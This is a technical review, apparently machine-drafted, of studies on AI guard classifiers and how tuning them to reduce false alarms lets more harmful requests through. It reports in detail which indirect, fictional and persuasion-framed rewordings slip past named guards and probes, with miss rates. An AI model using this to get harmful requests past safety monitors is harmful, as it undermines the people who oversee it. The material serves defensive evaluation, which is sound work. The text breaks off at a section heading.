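# Missed harmful requests when guard classifiers are tuned to flag less

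## What guard classifiers do and how their errors trade off

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model that screens the traffic of another, usually larger, AI model and labels each request or reply as harmful or harmless. Companies add guards to chatbots because training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests works only some of the time. A guard sometimes flags harmless text, so that a pharmacist asking about lethal doses gets a refusal, and sometimes misses harmful text. To reduce false alarms, developers can retrain the guard on harmless text that looks harmful or raise the score at which it flags text, but either change may also let more harmful requests through. This is most concerning for requests presented as fiction, teaching or professional work, where harmless and harmful wording overlap most.

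*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early guard built at Meta. Inan and colleagues started with a language model of seven billion parameters and trained it further on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and replies. Meta's in-house red team (people who attack a system to find its faults) had sorted the set into six categories of harm and a safe category. The guard takes a text and a written list of forbidden categories, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", with any violated categories on a second line. Earlier moderation tools did not distinguish between risks from the user and risks from the AI model. Inan and colleagues gave requests and replies separate instructions because users mostly ask for things and the model mostly supplies them.

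A developer can place a guard before the model, after it, or at both points. A guard before the model can stop a request before the model starts to reply, but it has to judge from the request alone. A guard after the model can check whether the model's story or lesson contains working instructions, but it has to wait for the text. Newer guards shorten the wait by scoring a reply as the model produces it. The streaming guard in the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) scores one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The guard in *PGuard* (2026) gives a verdict on the request before the reply starts and then scores each token of the reply, with separate thresholds for the two stages.

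Guards are also built in different ways. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur, et al., 2025) compares scoring services from model providers, small BERT-type text classifiers, and full language models that follow a written moderation prompt to accept or reject each text. Researchers also build probes, small classifiers that take the protected model's internal activations as input.

### From score to verdict

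Underneath the label there is usually a number. For a guard whose first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, compute a score from the raw values $z$ that the guard assigns to those two words:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The guard flags text if its score $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is at or above a threshold $\tau$. One system has presets at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.3 the guard flags borderline cases and catches more harmful text, while at 0.7 it flags only text it scores as unsafe with high confidence.

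A guard that prints the more likely of the two words also has a threshold, fixed at 0.5 whether or not that suits the traffic. The evaluation in *TWGuard* (2026) avoids this by recovering a score from the first token's log-probability. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which compares 19 guards, uses the printed labels, so it shows only one operating point (one pair of false-alarm rate and catch rate) for each guard.

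Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context. Its strict mode counts such text as unsafe and its loose mode counts it as safe, which gives users two operating points. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, put a threshold on Qwen3Guard and tuned it to a chosen false-alarm rate. Wang and Li's claim that guards of this kind have no usable score behind their printed text, and so can't be adjusted smoothly, therefore seems too strong.

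Developers normally choose $\tau$ using a small labelled set that they hold out from training. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) used 348 such items and chose 0.43 for its Bangla-language guard, to balance catching unsafe prompts against sparing safe ones, including those on sensitive subjects. It also offers 0.35 for anyone who wants to catch more unsafe prompts. The guard has a third outcome, "review", for texts whose scores are too evenly spread.

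### Counting the errors

When a guard is tested on items that people have already labeled harmful or harmless, each item falls into one of four groups: harmful items the guard flags (true positives, TP), harmful items it lets through (false negatives, FN), harmless items it flags (false positives, FP) and harmless items it lets through (true negatives, TN). The standard measures are all calculated from these four counts.

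$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} = 1 - \text{recall} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that it misses, which Kuamr and colleagues treat as the risk that remains once the guard is in place. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. The benchmark *TRACE* (2026) describes a high FPR as over-sensitivity, meaning that the guard blocks a lot of safe content. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

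Recall and the FNR are calculated only from harmful items, and the FPR only from harmless ones, so none of them changes merely because harmful requests become rarer. Precision and F1 do change, because they depend on both groups. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its developer tunes the guard to flag less, and the FPR drops from 5% to 1% while recall drops from 90% to 70%. Precision rises from about 1.8% to 6.5%, but the number of missed harmful requests rises from 10 to 30.

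| Invented example | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 5% | 1% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Harmless requests flagged (of 99,900) | 4,995 | 999 |
| Harmful requests missed (of 100) | 10 | 30 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| F1 on this traffic | 0.035 | 0.120 |
| F1 on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items | 0.923 | 0.819 |

On live traffic, the tuned guard wrongly flags far fewer harmless requests, and its F1 more than triples. It also misses three times as many harmful requests, but these 20 extra misses barely affect F1 because false flags far outnumber the other counts in the formula. On the balanced test set, the same tuning lowers F1 because the guard catches 200 fewer harmful requests and raises only 40 fewer false flags.

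Nothing about the guard differs between the last two rows of the table, only the share of harmful items. If that share is $\pi$, recall is $r$ and the FPR is $f$, then

$$F1 = \frac{2r\pi}{(1+r)\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For these two operating points, F1 is higher after tuning when $\pi$ is below about 11.5% and higher before tuning when $\pi$ is above it. Two developers could therefore make the same change, test it on different mixes, and honestly report opposite results. An F1 score is hard to interpret without the share of harmful items in the test set, and it doesn't show how the developer weighs the two errors. The pair of rates lets the developer weigh them explicitly. Here the tuning removes 3,996 false flags and adds 20 misses, so the developer has to judge whether one missed harmful request is worse than about 200 false flags.

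### The ROC curve

Each threshold gives a guard one pair of FPR and recall. Plotting all the pairs, with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical, produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers developed during the Second World War. Random guessing yields the diagonal. A perfect guard reaches the top left corner, where recall is 100% and the FPR is zero. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

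$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{harmful}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

Ties count half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Researchers disagree about whether the ROC curve is the right tool when harmful items are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that it can mislead because people misread specificity (one minus the FPR), and they prefer to plot precision against recall. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated classifiers at several class balances. For the same classifier, the precision-recall curve changed with the balance and the ROC curve did not. They argue that precision follows from recall, the FPR and the share of positives, so the ROC curve omits no information. That is correct,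 but it does not fully address the concern that people misread the plot. An FPR of 5% looks small on a plot, but in the invented example it produced 4,995 false flags.

For guards, the bigger problem with AUROC is that most of the area lies at FPRs no developer would accept. Richardson and colleagues simulate two classifiers that AUROC does not distinguish, although one is much better at low FPR. They advise against comparing areas when ROC curves cross, and suggest measuring the area only up to a limit such as an FPR of 10%. A simpler remedy is to report recall at a few low FPRs. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does this at 1%, 5% and 10%, because most real prompts are harmless. (It covers prompt-injection detectors, which look for hidden or overriding instructions rather than harmful topics.) Recall at a low FPR can be far below AUROC. In Karne's tests, Qwen3Guard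 had an AUROC of 0.85 on indirectly worded harmful requests but flagged only 40% of them at an FPR of 1%.

The same threshold can give very different FPRs on different test sets. For example, the guard in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) flagged 56% of harmless replies in one set and 4% in another. The FPR can also drift when the underlying model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures this drift for probes as the actual FPR divided by the target FPR, so a value of 1 means the old threshold still gives the target rate.

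### Moving along the curve and changing it

Raising the threshold moves a guard along its existing ROC curve. Any text that scores above the new threshold also scored above the old one, so the guard cannot catch a harmful request that it used to miss. Recall and the FPR therefore each fall or stay the same. An experiment is still useful for measuring how much recall falls, which depends on how many harmful requests score between the two thresholds.

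Retraining changes the scores, so the nesting argument no longer applies. Suppose a guard flags 1% of harmless requests at a threshold of 0.80. The developer retrains it on harmless look-alikes, their scores drop, and a threshold of 0.60 now gives the same 1%. A harmful request whose score went from 0.75 to 0.70 was missed before retraining and is now caught. Another whose score went from 0.85 to 0.50 was caught before and is now missed. Whether the gains outnumber the losses depends on what the guard learned from the new examples, and finding out requires retraining the guard and counting both.

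The count is fair only at a matched FPR, meaning that the experimenter sets each guard's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of the same harmless data. Otherwise, a better guard can't be distinguished from a more lenient one. Karne did this for every retrained guard, resetting its threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The invented guard above went from 5% FPR and 90% recall to 1% and 70%. If its developer got there by retraining, we would need the old guard's recall at a 1% FPR to judge the change. The retraining improved the guard if that recall was 60%. If it was 80%, the retraining made the guard worse, and raising the old guard's threshold would have been a better way to cut false alarms.

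Some retraining may do little more than change a guard's effective threshold. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made their guard more permissive on borderline items. That result alone doesn't show whether the guard ranked requests any better or just scored all of them lower. It also seems to conflict with a later passage in the same report, which describes a model trained on extra safe examples as the stricter of a pair.

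Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that any attempt to reduce missed harm must also reduce usefulness or usability. This is nearly true by definition when only the flagging threshold changes, because a threshold that catches more harmful requests also tends to flag more harmless ones. Whether it holds for retraining is an empirical question, although repeated retraining of HiveTraceGuard-Pro did tend to trade one type of error for the other on obfuscated text.

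### Hard negatives and framed requests

Hard negatives are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in topic, vocabulary or phrasing, and developers add them to a guard's training data. The Qwen team, for instance, paired a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake so that the guard would not treat the verb "make" as a sign of danger. Hard negatives also matter in testing. Inan and colleagues warn that one of their scoring methods drops texts from other harm categories when it tests for a given category, which may remove hard negatives and make the results too optimistic.

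If a style of wording appears in training only in examples labeled "safe", the guard can learn to treat the style itself as evidence of safety. Karne's retraining experiments found signs of this.

Developers often take look-alikes from over-refusal benchmarks, which are test sets of harmless requests that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. It was meant to test chat models, but researchers now run guards on it too. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) produced 80,000 prompts by having a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones and keeping those that a panel of models voted safe. The paper gives an illustrative estimate that just under 2% of the prompts that pass such a vote could still be harmful.

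Framed requests are hard for every method described here because the frame reveals so little about the person using it. A novelist, a chemistry teacher and someone planning a poisoning can all ask how a character would poison someone undetected. Cui and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks about popular shoplifting methods, a question that would suit a shoplifter equally well. If a frame is as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, it doesn't help tell them apart, and a guard should ignore it. Training data rarely has that balance, so a guard can learn to treat the frame as a sign of harm or of harmlessness. Over-refusal benchmarks help only partly with this problem. XSTest has some fictional and video-game questions, each a single sentence long. For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues told the rewriting model to avoid fictional and theoretical framing because it kept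 turning requests for crimes into requests for film scenes, so a guard could do well on OR-Bench and still block novelists' harmless requests.

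## Tests that reword the same harmful request

To measure how much recall a guard loses when developers tune it to flag less, we need to know its recall on framed and indirect requests before the tuning. Ordinary test sets measure this poorly because their fictional and blunt requests usually ask for different things, so lower recall on fiction could come from the topics rather than the framing. Some researchers instead write one harmful request in several ways and count how often a guard flags each version. If the versions ask for the same thing, any difference in flags comes from the wording.

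### Three versions of each request

Karne built such a test from three public sets of harmful requests (Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT). Each request has a blunt version that states the harmful aim outright, a direct version that names the act in neutral words, and an indirect version that only implies the aim. The indirect versions use hypotheticals, fictional frames, third parties and pretexts. The published rates combine all of these, so we can't tell whether fiction is harder for guards than, say, a professional pretext.

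Claude Opus 5, a language model, kept each original request as one of the three versions and wrote the other two. Only 14 of the originals were already indirect, so Opus 5 wrote nearly all of the indirect versions. Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then scored how explicit each version was from 1 to 10. Karne accepted a set of three only if the average score rose by at least two points at each step and both models agreed that the versions made the same request. Of the 647 final sets, 242 took more than one attempt. Another 67 requests dropped out, including 29 that Opus 5 refused to rewrite. Most of those 29 were biological, so the test has few biological requests.

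The same model wrote the versions and helped to judge them, so the human check matters. Two annotators looked at 100 sets in shuffled order. They judged that the three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of cases, and they picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of cases, against 17% expected from guessing. They mostly ranked the direct version above the blunt one. The indirect version therefore seems reliably less explicit than the other two, but the difference between direct and blunt is less certain.

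Length is another possible confound, but it can't explain the results alone. The median indirect version has 46 tokens, the direct one 20 and the blunt one 32. Flag rates rise from indirect to direct as the text gets shorter, and rise again from direct to blunt as it gets longer.

### How often guards flag each version

Karne tested seven monitors. Four are text guards: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons over a written policy before giving its verdict. The other three use the activations of the model they protect, Google's Gemma-4-31B. Two are probes trained on 3,000 labeled prompts, and the third, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Each monitor had one threshold for all three versions, set to give a 1% FPR on the WildChat prompts.

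Karne also recorded whether Gemma would comply with each request, because a missed request does little harm if the model refuses it anyway. Gemma replied eight times to every version, and Karne counted a version as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Of the 647 requests, Gemma answered 340 in the indirect version, 71 in the direct version and 12 in the blunt version.

| Monitor | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | Recall on indirect requests Gemma refuses | Recall on indirect requests Gemma answers |
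|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor flagged more requests as the wording got blunter. Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of the blunt requests but only 15% of the same requests in indirect wording. WildGuard missed 46% of the indirect versions despite an AUROC of 0.96 on them.

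These figures don't show that tuning caused the weakness, because nobody compared a guard with an earlier, less tuned copy of itself. Llama Guard 3 missed more indirect requests than any other guard, but it also differs from the others in its underlying model, training data and list of harm categories, and any of these could be the reason. Latent Guard involves no training, only averages over 200 prompts, and it still missed more than half of the indirect requests, so a guard can evidently have this weakness without any effort to cut its false alarms.

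The last two columns of the table show that the monitors caught a smaller share of the harmful requests that Gemma answered, where a miss matters most, than of those it refused. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and 4% of those it answered, a ratio of 6.4. On indirect requests, gpt-oss-safeguard had the smallest ratio, 1.1, but its ratio on direct requests was 2.0. Karne found the same pattern with a second protected model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests.

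Differences in severity might explain the ratio, because Gemma may answer the milder requests while the guards flag the more severe ones. To check this, Karne split the indirect results into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four text guards' combined recall was higher on requests Gemma refused than on those it answered, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. This weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because requests within a category can also differ in severity.

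The comparison is cleaner for the 344 requests that Gemma refuses when worded bluntly but answers when worded more softly, because the request itself stays the same. At a 1% false positive rate, 153 of these got past gpt-oss-safeguard, 177 past WildGuard, 245 past Qwen3Guard and 321 past Llama Guard 3. Karne also tried all 21 pairs of monitors, flagging a request if either monitor flagged it. At a shared false positive rate of 1%, no pair did better than the best single monitor.

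### The same test at other thresholds

The gap between refused and answered requests persisted at every FPR that Karne tried, from 0.1% to 10%, but its size changed a lot. At 10%, the ratio was still 3.1 for Llama Guard 3 but only 1.2 for Qwen3Guard and 1.1 for WildGuard. The number of misses also depended heavily on the threshold. The table below shows how many of the 344 requests got past each monitor. It omits gpt-oss-safeguard, whose scores bunch so close to 1 that the threshold meant to give a 10% FPR gave 7.2%.

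| Monitor | Missed at 0.1% FPR | Missed at 1% FPR | Missed at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 272 |
| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 245 | 85 |
| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 39 |
| Linear probe | 338 | 270 | 107 |
| Attention probe | 337 | 259 | 93 |
| Latent Guard | 320 | 261 | 170 |

Developers who can tolerate more false alarms can recover much of the recall by lowering the threshold. WildGuard missed 51% of these requests at a 1% false positive rate but only 11% at 10%. Karne concludes that lowering the threshold does not close the gap, which is true of the ratio. A developer who raised Qwen3Guard's threshold until it flagged 0.1% of ordinary prompts would miss all 344 requests.

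The miss rates also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the thresholds. Karne repeated the calibration on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations. The thresholds set on WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the LMSYS prompts. After Karne reset every monitor to flag 1% of them, Qwen3Guard missed 330 of the 344 requests instead of 245, and WildGuard missed 258 instead of 177. We should therefore treat the miss rates as specific to the calibration set and the ordering of the three wordings as the more reliable result.

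### Steering a guard toward bluntness

Why would a guard's verdict follow the wording so closely? Karne suspected that guards treat blunt wording itself as a sign of harm, and tested this on Qwen3Guard by changing its internal activations while leaving the text alone. The method starts with half of the 647 requests. At each of eight layers, Karne took the guard's activations on the blunt version of a request, subtracted its activations on the indirect version, and averaged the differences:

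$$e^{\ell} \propto \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left[h_i^{\ell}(\text{blunt}) - h_i^{\ell}(\text{indirect})\right]$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the activation for request $i$ at layer $\ell$, $S$ is the half of the requests used to compute the direction, and $e^{\ell}$ is the direction from indirect to blunt. From the other half, Karne then took the indirect requests that Gemma answers and pushed their activations along $e^{\ell}$. A push of strength 1 moves an activation by the average distance between an indirect request and its blunt version.

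Without a push, Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of these requests. With a push of strength 0.2, it flagged 57%, rising to 91% at 0.5 and all of them at 1. Pushes of the same size in random directions left the rate between 26% and 28%.

Karne made two further checks on whether the direction from indirect to blunt is just the guard's own representation of harm. The first removed the part of the push that lies along the guard's harm direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. The remaining push still raised the flag rate to 57% at half strength and 85% at full strength. The second, more telling check used a new direction computed from 450 harmless prompts, each rewritten at the three levels of bluntness. Harmless prompts have no harmful aim to state, so this direction should mostly capture bluntness. It raised the flag rate to 70% at half strength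 and 96% at full strength.

The test covers one guard and one kind of intervention. Removing a single average direction can't rule out that information about harm sits elsewhere in the activations, and Karne presents the result as consistent with the flag rates rather than as proof. Strong pushes may also produce activations that no real text would produce. At double strength, even random pushes disrupted the guard, and its flag rate fell to 7%. The test applied the pushes only to harmful requests, so we don't know how many harmless requests the guard would flag under the same push.

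### Whether a softened request is a milder one

Karne judges Gemma's answers against the original request rather than the softened one. This addresses the objection that an indirect request is milder, so a model may be right to answer it and a guard right to let it pass. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), two automatic graders both rated at least one of the answers harmful. Two annotators also read 200 of the answers next to the original requests, without knowing that Gemma might have received a different wording. One judged 198 out of 198 usable for the original purpose, and the other 194 out of 200.

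This is a good reply to the claim that softened requests produce harmless answers, but it doesn't fully answer a narrower version of the objection, about what a guard can know. If a novelist and a poisoner would send the same indirect text, a miss reflects the limits of screening requests more than a flaw in the guard, however harmful the answer is.

To separate these cases, a test needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Karne's baseline only partly meets this need. Before any retraining, Qwen3Guard flagged 1.4% of 2,000 ordinary harmless prompts and 0.6% of the same prompts in indirect wording, so indirect wording alone did not make it flag more. But those prompts came from everyday chats, and harmless requests about dangerous subjects are harder to classify.

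### Harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapping

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, rebuilt Latent Guard on 15 open models and tested it on 2,248 reworded requests. Of these, 600 came from WildJailbreak, which uses the same jailbreak-style wrapping for harmful and harmless content. Half of the 600 were harmful and half were harmless.

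The sum of a guard's FPR and FNR is a simple check on whether it can tell harmful wrapped prompts from harmless ones. A guard that flags a share $q$ of all wrapped prompts regardless of their content has an FPR of $q$ and an FNR of $1-q$, so its sum is always 1. A perfect guard has a sum of 0. At its published threshold, Latent Guard's sum was between 0.78 and 0.96 on all 15 models, which is close to guessing. The individual rates varied widely, so either one alone would be misleading. With Qwen3-32B as the protected model, Latent Guard missed 80% of the wrapped harmful requests and flagged 3% of the wrapped harmless ones. With Gemma-3-12B, it missed 11% and flagged 79%.

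Llama Guard 3 did better on the same prompts. It missed 43% of the harmful ones and flagged 7% of the harmless ones, so its two error rates sum to 0.50. Its 57% recall is a useful baseline for a widely used text guard on disguised requests. Unlike most published recall figures, it comes with the false positive rate on harmless requests in the same disguise.

Mishra and colleagues also compared the monitors with the protected model's own refusals, which need no separate monitor. On the full set of reworded requests, the median model refused 32% of the harmful ones and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless requests as the model had refused. Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests, fewer than the model refused, and Llama Guard 3 caught about 40%.

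The harmless set is much harder to classify than everyday chat because it includes wrapped requests and ordinary instructions with one or two violent-sounding words added. When the thresholds were set on clean harmless prompts instead, at a median false positive rate of about 1%, Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of the reworded harmless prompts.

Many of these successes may not be harmful. Mishra and colleagues counted a request as answered if the model's reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, then had another model read a sample of the replies. Only 13 of 135 supposed answers to harmful requests gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals in words not on the list. Karne's figure of 86% is far higher, but Karne used judges rather than phrase matching and counted a success if any sampled reply was harmful, while Mishra and colleagues took a single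 reply per request. The studies also used different wordings. Both figures can be right, but neither measures how often real users would get harmful help.

### Harmful requests with harmless twins

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests activation probes on 450 pairs of requests that share a topic and form but differ in what the person wants, rather than on rewordings of one request. For example, someone analyzing malware during an authorized incident response uses much the same vocabulary as someone adapting it for an attack. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labeled them by hand.

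Schwarz trained one probe for each of five open models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, so the two groups differed in topic as well as intent. Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests, then applied the probes unchanged to a main group of 70 pairs.

The probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on the broad test data, with an AUROC between 0.996 and 0.999. On the pairs, the AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests paired with them. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. At the same thresholds, the probes flagged no more than 1.2% of the safe questions in XSTest, so a developer who tested only on XSTest would have found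 almost no over-flagging.

The probes scored the harmful request above its harmless twin in 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores also varied by topic, so a harmless request on one dangerous subject could easily score above a harmful request on another, and no single threshold worked well for all topics. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was between 23% and 33%.

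Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the same broad data, had the opposite problem: they blocked only 0% to 21% of the harmless twins but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. Because this compares different classifiers with different thresholds, it doesn't prove that reducing false alarms always lowers recall this much. Classifiers trained on matched pairs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs for the three models tested. The activations contained the information needed to tell the twins apart, but the probes trained on an easy contrast had not learned to use it.

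The results apply to probes rather than text guards, and the pairs are synthetic. The main labels also depend on one person's judgment, although a separate model agreed with 94% of them when shown each request on its own. The findings of Schwarz and Karne are still compatible. Changing the wording of a request while keeping its harmful aim produced misses, and changing the aim while keeping the topic and form produced false alarms.

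### Persuasion, fiction and role-play

Harmful requests that include a justification are closest to the educational and professional framing that concerns developers. The persuasion set from Mishra and colleagues has 750 harmful requests, each with an argument that makes it look legitimate. The median model refused only about 5% of them. Of the requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged in their plain version, it flagged just 11% once the argument was added. In Karne's tests, Qwen3Guard caught 8% of persuasion-framed requests at a 1% false positive rate before any retraining, compared with 68% of a group of adversarial prompts.

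On the persuasion set, the framing changed Llama Guard 3's scores but hardly affected how well it ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. Its AUROC fell by at most 0.03, so Mishra and colleagues attribute its misses to the threshold rather than the ranking. Karne's indirect wording lowered the same guard's AUROC much more, from 0.99 on blunt requests to 0.70. The studies use different harmless prompts, which may account for part of this difference. Another likely reason is that a persuasive argument can still state the harmful act openly, while Karne's rewriting model was instructed to avoid explicit harm vocabulary. If so, a lower threshold would recover many requests that come with a justification and far fewer that only hint at their aim.

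There is less evidence on requests reworded as fiction or role-play. WildGuardTest, a common benchmark, contains both plain and adversarial prompts, but papers often give a single score for all of them. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 87.5% on this benchmark for its own guard and 88.9% for both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. A pooled F1 doesn't show recall on the adversarial prompts alone, and two guards with the same score could fail on different types of prompt.

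GLiGuard, a small guard with 0.3 billion parameters, judges a text's safety, harm categories and jailbreak strategies in one pass. Zaratiana and colleagues inspected a sample of its errors by hand across five benchmarks. Among the genuine misses, the main pattern was harmful requests inside elaborate stories or role-play personas, and they suggest that a long narrative dilutes the signs of harm. The guard also missed harm expressed through indirect phrasing and requests for persuasive misinformation that looked like ordinary writing tasks. They give no rates, so we can't tell how common these misses are.

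They also dispute many of the benchmark labels. Some items labeled harmful were jokes, accounts of sports injuries, or fragments of longer conversations that nobody could classify without the rest. Developers have an interest in explaining away their product's errors, but the fragments do look like a flaw in the benchmarks. The developers also found that GLiGuard had flagged harmless prompts because they used violent words figuratively, and a harmless marketing request that opened with a phrase typical of jailbreaks.

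GLiGuard can label a prompt with a jailbreak strategy, such as role-play or hypothetical framing. Zaratiana and colleagues tested a rule that treats any prompt with such a label as unsafe. F1 rose from 95.8% to 98.5% on HarmBench, where attacks are common, but fell from 73.0% to 70.3% on a moderation benchmark from OpenAI. They attribute losses of this kind to extra false alarms on borderline prompts. The average gain over five benchmarks was 0.2 points, and they left the rule out of the guard's default settings.

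## Experiments that add hard negatives to training

Tests with reworded requests show which requests a finished guard misses, but not why. To learn whether hard negatives cause misses, researchers have to train the same guard with and without them and compare the two versions. The most detailed such experiment found that recall fell sharply on harmful requests that come with a justification. Two studies of prompt-injection detectors found little or no drop in recall, but they checked less broadly.

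### Retraining Qwen3Guard with OR-Bench

Karne split the 647 harmful requests into 450 for training and 197 for testing, and kept all three wordings of a request on the same side of the split. Karne trained each guard from a copy of Qwen3Guard, with one pass over data that held equal numbers of harmful and harmless rows. Each version was trained three times with different random seeds, and the results were averaged. The results below use a threshold reset after training to give a 1% FPR on the WildChat prompts.

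Karne trained the simplest guard on the 450 harmful requests in their original wording and on 1,350 ordinary chat prompts. Very few of those requests were indirect, so the guard's training data contained almost no indirect harmful text. For the next guard, Karne added 1,350 prompts from OR-Bench as hard negatives. Two more guards trained on all three wordings of each harmful request, one with ordinary harmless prompts and the other with 450 harmless prompts that Karne had also rewritten in three wordings. The last guard in this group trained on the rewritten harmful and harmless prompts plus the same 1,350 OR-Bench prompts.

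Karne measured recall on the 105 held-out indirect requests that Gemma answers and on 24 outside test sets. Twenty-one of the outside sets are reworded versions of SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and five of those add a persuasive justification, such as an appeal to authority or expert opinion. The other three are adversarial sets from WildJailbreak, WildGuardTest and ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts. Karne removed any test item that closely matched a training text.

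| Training data | Recall, held-out indirect requests | Recall, all 24 outside sets | Recall, persuasion sets | Recall, adversarial sets | Safe XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 24% | 44% | 8% | 68% | 0.4% |
| Original requests | 42% | 46% | 12% | 57% | 13.7% |
| Original requests + OR-Bench | 4% | 33% | 0% | 27% | 9.6% |
| Harmful rewrites | 98% | 64% | 58% | 77% | 11.2% |
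| Harmful and harmless rewrites | 89% | 55% | 36% | 69% | 9.4% |
| Harmful and harmless rewrites + OR-Bench | 91% | 44% | 4% | 44% | 8.3% |

Adding OR-Bench to the original requests cut recall on the held-out indirect requests from 42% (95% interval 34% to 51%) to 4% (1% to 7%). The retrained guard caught none of the persuasion-framed requests. It did worse than the unmodified Qwen3Guard on every recall measure in the table, so a developer would have been better off not retraining.

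With rewrites on both sides, adding the same OR-Bench prompts did not lower recall on the held-out requests, which went from 89% to 91%. Recall fell only on the outside sets, from 55% to 44% overall and from 36% to 4% on persuasion-framed requests. The untouched guard's overall recall on these sets was also 44%, but it caught more persuasion-framed and adversarial requests. The retrained guard made up the difference on the other 16 sets, which include misspelled and translated requests.

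In return, the OR-Bench prompts bought very little. False alarms on XSTest fell from 13.7% to 9.6% in one case and from 9.4% to 8.3% in the other, and both guards still flagged about twenty times as many safe questions as the untouched guard. On ordinary harmless prompts, every guard in the table stayed close to 1%. (For the last guard in the table, Karne gives 1.3% in one place and 0.7% in another, a discrepancy too small to matter here.)

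### Why the threshold can't explain the loss

Hard negatives tend to lower a guard's scores generally. If the scores stayed in the same order, recall at a 1% FPR wouldn't change, because the threshold could be lowered until it again flagged 1% of the WildChat prompts. A fall in recall from 42% to 4% therefore means that the order changed, and many harmful indirect requests now score below ordinary prompts that they would otherwise have outscored.

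Measurements inside the guards are consistent with this. Karne measured how far requests lie along each guard's harm direction, in standard deviations of ordinary harmless text. On the indirect requests that Gemma answers, the guard trained on original requests averaged 3.9. With OR-Bench added to the training data, the average was 1.0, below the unmodified guard's 2.2. These measurements come from a single seed and include requests from the training set, so they support the recall figures but are not independent evidence.

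A recalibrated comparison still depends on the FPR the experimenter picks. Karne also compared guards at FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, but included only the original guard and two retrained without OR-Bench prompts. A developer willing to flag 5% of ordinary traffic might recover some of the loss, but these experiments don't show how much.

### The shortcut account

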